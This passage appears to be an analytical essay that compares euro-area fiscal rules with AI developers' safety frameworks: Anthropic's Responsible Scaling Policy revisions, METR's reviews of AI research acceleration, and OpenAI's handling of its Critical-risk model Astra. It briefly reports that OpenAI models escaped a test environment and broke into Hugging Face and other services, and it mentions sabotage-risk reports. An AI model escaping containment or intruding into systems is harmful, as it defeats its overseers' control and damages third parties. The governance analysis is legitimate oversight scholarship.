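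The votes of November 2003 fit this account fairly well. Earlier that year, the Commission had forecast 2004 deficits of 3.5% of GDP for France, 3.2% for Portugal, 3.1% for Italy and 2.9% for Germany. None of the four voted to send another country a formal notice. For the six euro countries that did, the Commission had forecast deficits of 2.4% or less or, in Finland's case, a surplus. Ireland and Luxembourg are the exceptions, because they chose leniency despite forecast deficits of only 0.9% and 1.2%.

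Leniency also becomes more likely as the number of offenders grows. In de Haan and colleagues' model, a government compares its political gain from a large deficit with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. They assume that punishing one country is politically easier than punishing many. If the gain is 2 points, the penalty is 10 and a lone offender has a 50% chance of paying, the expected penalty is 5 and the government complies. If several countries are over the limit and the chance falls to 10%, the expected penalty is 1 and the government joins them. Both situations can persist because no government gains by changing course alone. Anthropic has made the related argument that an AI developer gains little by stopping if its competitors carry on.

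One remedy is to bar offenders from voting on one another. *Voting in EMU* (Irlenbusch, Leopold‐Wildburger and colleagues, 2003) tested this in a laboratory version of the Pact and found it "surprisingly successful". A later experiment, *An experimental analysis of voting in the Stability and Growth Pact* (Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2006), found that large countries blocked punishment more often than small ones, and that excluding offenders from the vote made the Pact stricter.

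The exclusion would have made less difference to the real vote. Without Germany, the notice to France would have needed 34 of 50 votes, and it had 30. If Portugal, whose procedure was still open, had also lost its vote, the notice would have needed 30 of 45 and passed with exactly that number. But the earlier finding that France had not acted effectively, which the Commission considered essential, would still have failed, because it had 37 votes and needed 42. These figures assume that nobody else would have voted differently, which is doubtful because ministers often consider whether a motion will pass when deciding how to vote.

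### Can a smaller fine be a stronger threat?

A fine deters a government only if the government expects to pay it. A €500 million fine with a 40% chance of being imposed is a stronger threat than a €5 billion fine with a 1% chance, because the expected loss is €200 million rather than €50 million.

Ministers tend to be less likely to impose a fine the larger it is, because a large fine also hurts them. They need the offender's cooperation on other matters, and they may have to answer for a deeper slump. De Haan and colleagues add that fines worsen the deficits they are supposed to prevent. A fine of 0.3% of GDP would have raised France's deficit from 4.2% to 4.5%. By the time ministers vote on a fine, the money is already spent and the main remaining benefit is the warning to other governments, so the threat to fine is itself a time-inconsistent promise.

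An article published by the IMF (2004) proposed reserving fines for extreme cases and otherwise relying on pressure from other governments. It also called for independent watchdogs, which might help, since the governments meant to apply that pressure had just let France and Germany off.

The EU's record is consistent with the argument about size but does not prove it. The fine that ministers imposed on Spain for misreporting was small, but they may also have been willing to impose it because few of them expected their own governments to commit the same offence. A fine can also be too small to deter. A government that values extra spending before an election at €1 billion may accept a €500 million fine.

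### Several chances to pass

Decision-makers can also give way by choosing among methods after they have seen the results. Suppose that a case has a 20% chance of passing on any one method, and that there are five defensible methods. If the methods are independent, so that the result on one does not affect the odds on another, the chance that the case passes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

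If a case needs to pass under only one of five independent methods, a test that should reject four cases in five will let through about two in three, even though each method is reasonable on its own. Real methods are rarely independent. The alternative benchmarks for Lithuania's inflation in 2006, for example, all used the same Lithuanian figure of 2.7%. If the five methods always agreed, the chance of passing would stay at 20%, so for methods that tend to agree it lies between 20% and 67%.

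Somebody who wants to refuse can also try several methods and pick one that the case fails. If the case has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent methods, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, so the outcome depends mostly on who chooses the method.

This can happen without bad faith, because people tend to check the method after an unwelcome result and stop once they get a welcome one. One remedy is to hold each method to a stricter standard, as researchers do when they look at a clinical trial's results repeatedly. For five independent methods to have only a 20% chance of producing at least one pass, each would have to pass only 4.4% of cases. Choosing one method in advance is usually simpler.

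### When should a limit bend?

Keeping every promise would also be a poor policy. A government that kept spending below a fixed ceiling through an earthquake or a banking collapse would do harm that the people who set the ceiling never intended. The difficulty is allowing exceptions for such emergencies without allowing them in every other case.

In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, a government wants low inflation but is tempted to create surprise inflation, as in Kydland and Prescott's example. It appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers the inflation people expect, but the banker does too little when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but suffers a fixed loss if it does so.

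Suppose the government incurs a penalty of 5 points for overriding the banker. In an ordinary recession, overriding would gain it 2 points before the penalty, so it leaves the banker alone. In a severe recession, it would gain 12. The banker can foresee this and gives way just enough to make overriding not worthwhile, so the government never has to use its power. The best penalty is large enough to stop the government from overriding the banker whenever it is tempted, but small enough that the banker sometimes has to adapt. The model assumes that the government and the banker both see how bad the shock is, and that the public understands the arrangement.

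In a later article, Lohmann traces such a cost to an audience that will punish the people who override an institution, for instance by no longer trusting it. Some departures from a rule damage its credibility, while others pass unnoticed. The European Central Bank tried to impose this kind of cost when it protested in 2003. NASA's launch constraint had no such audience, since senior managers apparently did not know about it, so the people who waived it risked very little punishment.

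An escape clause can also create the emergency it is meant for. If investors expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate, they demand higher interest, which makes the exchange rate more expensive to defend.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied when a simple cap is better than a more complicated rule. They wrote mainly about people who save too little, but they apply the same mathematics to government spending. Their model makes four assumptions:

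- The government always values public spending more than citizens do.
- Only the government learns how much spending is really needed that year, so a rule cannot refer to the need directly.
- Nobody can reward or charge the government for its choice.
- The government cannot break the rule.

Under these assumptions, the best rule always includes an upper limit on spending. When the need is very high, the government would spend more than citizens could want in any circumstances, so there is no reason to leave its spending uncapped.

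The best cap is the amount citizens would want for the average need among the years in which it binds. Suppose need is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, where 1 is normal, and the government acts as if every need were 25% greater than it is. The best cap then starts to bind when need reaches 1:

1 × 1.25 = average need from 1 to 1.5 = 1.25

The cap allows the spending citizens would want at a need of 1.25. It binds in half of all years, and in the quarter of years with the greatest need it allows too little. If the government exaggerated by only 10%, the best cap would start to bind at a need of 1.25, and so would bind in one year out of four. The right cap is therefore sometimes too tight, and a single year of hardship is not evidence that it was set badly.

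A cap alone is the best rule only if the likelihood of a need does not fall too sharply as the need grows. Otherwise, a rule that forbids some intermediate amounts of spending can do better, because it makes many governments spend less and only a few spend more. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected two other results in the original paper, showing that the best rule may include deliberate waste as a kind of penalty, even when need can take any value in a range.

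No EU government was incapable of breaking the 3% limit, so Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, dropped that assumption. In their model the government can borrow what it likes, and society can only threaten it with a penalty. The penalty hurts society too, and it has a maximum size. The two sides judge the outcome as follows:

society: need × value of spending + δ × (value of the future − penalty)

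government: need × value of spending + β × δ × (value of the future − penalty)

Here δ is the normal weight on the future, and β, a number below 1, represents the government's bias towards the present. A government with a β of 0.8 gives the penalty only 80% of the weight that society does, so the bias that makes it overspend also makes the penalty a weaker deterrent.

They reach three main conclusions, the last two under a condition on how likely different needs are:

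- Penalties should be all or nothing. Because they hurt everyone, a mild penalty for a mild breach is wasteful.
- The best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum feasible penalty for any breach. If that penalty is too weak to enforce the ideal limit, the limit should be looser.
- If penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, the best rule lets the government break the limit in extreme years and pay the penalty.

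Halac and Yared cite IMF figures that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time, and they argue that a breach need not mean that a rule has failed. Their argument is fair, but it does not excuse what happened in 2003, because in their model a government faces a penalty for its breach, and France and Germany broke the limit without one.

The model also assumes that society can commit to a penalty that will hurt society too. Making that commitment is the most difficult part of the problem, and ministers could not do it. Recommending a maximum penalty is therefore compatible with the case for smaller fines, because a fine that nobody will impose is not feasible.

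### Were the euro's numbers worth defending?

Some economists thought it would be right to ignore the euro's limits because the numbers were bad. In *Should we Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, Buiter (1992) called the 3% and 60% figures arbitrary and predicted "unnecessary hardship" for countries that tried to meet them. Buiter, Giancarlo Corsetti and Nouriel Roubini argued at greater length in 1993 that the deficit limit treats borrowing to build a railway like borrowing to pay salaries, and makes too little allowance for slumps. They also objected that both limits are the same for countries with very different rates of growth and inflation.

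In 1998 Barry Eichengreen and Charles Wyplosz questioned most of the usual arguments for the Pact. They worried that it would use up political effort that governments needed to reform their labour markets. Lindbeck and Niepelt later noted that such rules can conflict with reasonable national aims, such as fighting unemployment or keeping tax rates steady.

Eichengreen proposed giving a country one point each for reforming its budget process, its pensions, and its labour market and unemployment insurance. A country with all three points would be exempt from the numerical limits, since it would be unlikely to run chronic deficits. This scheme addresses the causes of deficits more directly than the limits do, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a reform, and that is easier to dispute than whether a deficit is above 3%.

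The case for a fiscal limit is stronger than the case for these particular numbers. An economic letter from the San Francisco Fed acknowledges criticism of the standard arguments for a limit but presents a better one, based on a model by the economist Michael Woodford. If governments can run chronic deficits, a currency union has reason to constrain them. A speed limit of 50 km/h is also arbitrary, since 48 or 53 would work about as well, but drivers and police need to agree on one number.

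A badly chosen number is a better reason to change the limit for everyone, preferably before anyone has crossed it, than to excuse the first large country that does. The main objections were in print by 1993, and governments still adopted the Pact four years later, so France and Germany could not credibly claim to have discovered the problem in 2003.

### Learning or giving way?

People who relax a threshold nearly always say that they have learned something, and sometimes they have. Four questions help to tell the difference:

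- Did the change come before anyone knew the result? If so, nobody could have designed it to rescue a particular case.
- Could the evidence have moved the line the other way? A review that can only loosen a limit is not much of a review.
- Who gained? Be more suspicious if the people who changed the rule were the ones about to break it.
- Did they go on reporting results against the old standard? If they did, outsiders can see what the change let through.

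A change can fail some of these tests and still be right, as the Bank of England's decision to drop its unemployment threshold probably was. When a change fails a test, the people making it should explain it better than usual.

The 2005 reform of the Pact fails on timing, because it came after France and Germany had broken the limit. The reformers can say their arguments were not new, since the Council had largely accepted Commission proposals for a more flexible reading of the Pact in March 2003, eight months before the vote on France and Germany. But by then the Council had already found Portugal's and Germany's deficits excessive.

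The reform does slightly better on direction, because governments also promised to reduce their deficits faster in good years, so evidence of a boom could in principle require more of them. But governments faced no penalty for breaking this promise, while the new excuses could spare them a fine. De Haan and colleagues had concluded from the first few years that the rules should, if anything, become stricter, because the governments in trouble had failed to save while their economies were growing.

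The reform also fails the test of who gained, because France and Germany helped negotiate changes that suited them. Reporting is the only test it passes easily, because Eurostat kept publishing deficits that anyone could compare with the 3% limit.

Governments could have made the reform much easier to defend by applying it only to future breaches and finishing the French and German cases under the old rules. The reform would still have treated slumps more sensibly, but the two largest countries in the euro would have had to wait to benefit from it.

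## How has Anthropic applied its threshold for automated AI research?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since 2023. It mostly made these changes before any model had clearly crossed the threshold concerned, though sometimes only just before, whereas some of the governments that loosened the Stability and Growth Pact in 2005 had already broken it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to identify the point where AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. When the company determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, it had already withdrawn its unconditional promise to stop.

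### A safety margin that nobody could measure

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and specified tests that would show when this had happened.

The tests were supposed to include a safety margin by flagging a model when its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should flag it at 100. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600.

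In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the preset tests and the sixfold margin. It kept its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but its staff now had to make a general case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and the science of testing was too immature for Anthropic to predict how large the margin should be.

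The first reason is good because tests of AI go out of date quickly. The second is weaker, since not knowing how much margin is enough is normally a reason for a larger one. Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully kept to the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic volunteered this information, which counts in its favour, but it was also dropping a requirement it had just failed to meet.

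The same revision added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

### Eight days before a release

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic reduced the range of attackers covered by ASL-3, its next level of protection, which included measures to stop thieves from copying a model. The standard already excluded the hardest case, highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

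Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it. It also said that few employees were in a position to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on anything the company had learned that spring. Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when no model was about to require the protection.

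In other respects Anthropic was cautious with Opus 4. It applied ASL-3 before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, because it could no longer rule that out.

### The end of the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic would have had to produce such a report in some form if the model had crossed the threshold.

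Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. An earlier edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* had allowed Anthropic to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far from the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. The recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also removed the threshold for entry-level research, although it added a category for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage.

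Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that it had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

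One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected in a comment that this did not match Karnofsky's earlier writing. Karnofsky had promoted such policies as a way to build broad agreement on conditional pauses, and had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments". The objection has some force, because people who supported the policy expecting a pause got little from a warning that the company might change its mind.

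In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A rival's behaviour is a fair reason to make a promise conditional but a weaker reason to withdraw it before the condition has arisen, and Anthropic kept only narrow promises to delay.

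### What counts as a doubling?

Under the current policy, Anthropic can meet the research threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which became important in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" with three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
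- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Double the rate means two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, which together make training 9 times as effective. A year at double the rate would therefore make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18 times.

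Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Suppose it doubled the rate at which methods improve, so that they became 9 times as efficient in a year instead of 3. Computing power would still only triple, so the total gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half years of normal progress and well short of the threshold.

The original wording from February 2026 referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In a research note of 8 July, listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that AI had probably more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. He based this estimate on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before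 AI, and on standard economic assumptions. If the threshold had referred to researcher productivity, Anthropic might already have crossed it.

On the same day, Anthropic settled a second ambiguity. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would have slowed to 5 without AI tools, but with them stays at 10. AI has then doubled what the pace would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

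The new baseline could also be higher than the old one. If progress sped up by 30% in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, and that pace lasted for three generations of models, the threshold would rise from 2 to 2.6 times the earlier rate.

### Did the revisions pass the tests?

All five changes gave Anthropic some freedom, since it writes the rules it has to follow. The table's entries are judgements on the other three tests for whether a change came from learning or from giving way to pressure.

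| Change | Made before the result was known? | Did anything get stricter? | Can outsiders check the old standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: preset tests and sixfold margin dropped | Mostly: no model had crossed, but Anthropic had missed the margin | Yes: a new research threshold | No |
| May 2025: more insiders excluded | No: eight days before the first release under the standard | No | No, though the old wording is public |
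| February 2026: promise to pause withdrawn | Only just: the research threshold was getting hard to rule out | Yes: regular public risk reports | Partly: the reports must compare Anthropic with its industry recommendations |
| April 2026: progress counts, productivity does not | Probably | No | Partly, from data on productivity |
| July 2026: a steady pace does not count | Only just: a week before the cut-off date for the next risk report | No | Partly, if Anthropic publishes its estimates |

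The April change is the easiest to defend. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in May and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, so outsiders had no sign that the choice of wording would soon determine the outcome of an assessment. METR was much less impressed by the evidence, because Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

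The May 2025 change looks worst, because it only loosened a requirement and came just before Anthropic had to meet it. The July change is harder to judge. Its reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic was about to publish an estimate so close to two that a small change in the baseline could decide the result.

The rules that Anthropic tightened in 2026 were mostly procedural. In late April, for instance, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The trust has no financial interest in Anthropic and will elect most of the company's directors. Such procedures make it harder to hide that a threshold has been crossed, but they do not determine what happens afterward.

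### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. Anthropic found that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by "less than a factor of 2", so the threshold had not been met. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, is that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

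The unpublished version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the central estimate just below two and described that figure as more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR had access to that version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said it was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In the policy's example, that is a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold.

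"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but much less informative than "about 2" would have been. Anthropic's verdict may still have been right. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR, as well as those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing Anthropic employees and examining internal data. The table's figures for the October study come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

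| Estimate | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | Not given |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | Not given |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising |

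Anyone who wanted a particular answer could have found a respectable method that gave it. The estimate also depends on which models are included. In a commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

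METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The policy's threshold is double the pace expected without AI, which would be 2.4, so on this reading METR's central estimate is below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote separately from the team, read the same report and policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

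Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also saw Anthropic's internal data, whereas Eurostat had no legal power to audit Greece's internal data when it questioned the country's budgets in 2004.

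Anthropic's policy did not yet require it to accept such a review. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the risk reports, but the August one won him over because it revealed alarming details that the company could have withheld.

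### The determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its documents for investors were the first to report that the threshold had been crossed. American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such documents, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be exact than its voluntary policy did.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that this had already occurred. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. METR published its two reports three days later.

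On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. One of the policy's better features is that it lets Anthropic act on what it expects. American bank regulators often acted too late because they had to wait for capital to fall. Benchmark scores also lag, since the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test the result. Anthropic could have kept waiting for firmer evidence, and could have found plenty of arguments for doing so in the wording of the threshold.

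The determination was only partly an admission against the company's interest. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, observed of the 2 November filing that such disclosures advertise Anthropic's technical lead while warning investors that safety measures could slow its business. Because Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision, outsiders cannot check the November determination or fully check the August denial.

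### What did the threshold require?

Meeting the threshold in 2026 did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this point:

- finish ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies;
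- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, with at least one independent review.

Several of these projects were already under way. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. It recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue convincingly that neither malicious insiders with the highest level of access nor even governments with top-tier hackers could misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls should also cover the chief executive. In 2025, Anthropic had left protection against sophisticated insiders out of its own ASL-3 standard, judging that the models of the time did not warrant it.

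The policy still contains two promises to delay development, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

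Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic can also carry on when it is uncertain, because both promises require firm evidence about other companies, and those companies have good reason to keep it secret. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

The company also had a lot of money at stake. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) had already contrasted METR's findings with a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October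 filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

The policy leaves Anthropic free to slow down alone. In April the company clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where neither promise applies. But the policy sets no condition under which Anthropic must use this option, so the company would decide whether to pause and for how long.

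## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest risk level?

OpenAI paused some of its work on a model called Astra, added safeguards, and released the model 27 days after first warning that it might be too dangerous. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest risk level, "Critical", because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still required the company to halt development at that level, although Anthropic had by then withdrawn its own unconditional promise to stop.

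### What the Critical level required

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards. If the model still scored "critical" with safeguards, OpenAI could not develop it further, except to make it safer. If the score came down to "high", OpenAI could continue development but could not release the model until it scored "medium" or lower.

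The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI also has to build what it specifies, even though the halt condition, taken literally, requires only a specification.

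| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided | "Across all software projects" | "In many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Must development stop? | Yes, unless safeguards have lowered the risk | Yes |
| Until when? | Safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
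| What does release require? | Safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, unless the board overrules it | The same |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible |

The change in the first row made the framework stricter, because a model can reach Critical without being able to break into all software. A model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general instruction, and that part of the definition did not change.

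The condition for release became vaguer. The 2023 version defined "medium", so repeating the tests would show whether a model had come down to that level. The 2025 version does not define "sufficiently", just as the euro's treaty did not define "sufficiently diminishing" debt. OpenAI explained the change by saying that repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards was a "flawed approach" and that assessing each safeguard would be more thorough. This is a fair point, because a model that refuses to answer test questions can look harmless even if somebody could trick it into answering.

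Both versions leave the judgement to the same people. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses decides, and can do so without the group. The 2023 version also included an outside check. In its example of a model forecast to become critical for cybersecurity, a third-party audit confirms that the safeguards work before development continues, provided OpenAI can find qualified auditors. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed that version but thought its critical thresholds were too high, and noted that it relied on the company to follow its spirit and not game the metrics.

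OpenAI has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as the one California law requires it to publish and follow. OpenAI must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. The document repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word as "Tier 3", but it contains no instruction to halt. That instruction is in the voluntary framework, so it probably has little legal force.

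### What if a rival goes first?

The 2025 version also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
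- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that stop 99 out of 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60. Attackers can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness protects fewer people than before. Under the clause, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 80 but not to 50, because it must stay stricter than the least careful company. If another company then released a model whose safeguards stopped only 20, OpenAI could lower its requirement again, possibly to a very low level.

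OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the conditions as limits on this freedom, and they do limit it. The requirement for a public acknowledgement is probably the most useful, because it would at least let outsiders date the change. But OpenAI itself would judge the effect on overall risk. Rivals can also influence its decisions without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026.

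### From first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident when it became concerned about Astra. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services.

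Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official confirming that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually.

On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a fuller account of what it had stopped. It describes three overlapping pauses, of which only the second was clearly a response to the threshold. The first and third affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

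| What OpenAI paused | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some for Astra | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | The warning of 7 August | Case by case; much was still paused on 18 August |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | Both, according to OpenAI | 28 August |

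The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). But it is weak evidence that the threshold worked, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later attributed the pause to the break-in.

OpenAI said the delays were expensive. Monitoring its models more closely added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

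On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

The halt was largely irrelevant because, by the time OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical, it already considered its safeguards sufficient. The 2025 framework listed safeguards for the High standard but none for Critical, so OpenAI had to work out what Critical required while Astra was in development. It did so in August, when Astra was only suspected of being Critical, and some training and testing of the model continued under the new controls.

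OpenAI had good reason to act on a suspicion, because doing so is safer than waiting for proof and the framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as a company forecast points to Critical. But a developer that chooses when to make the determination can also meet the conditions for ending a halt before the halt formally begins.

### The promised revision

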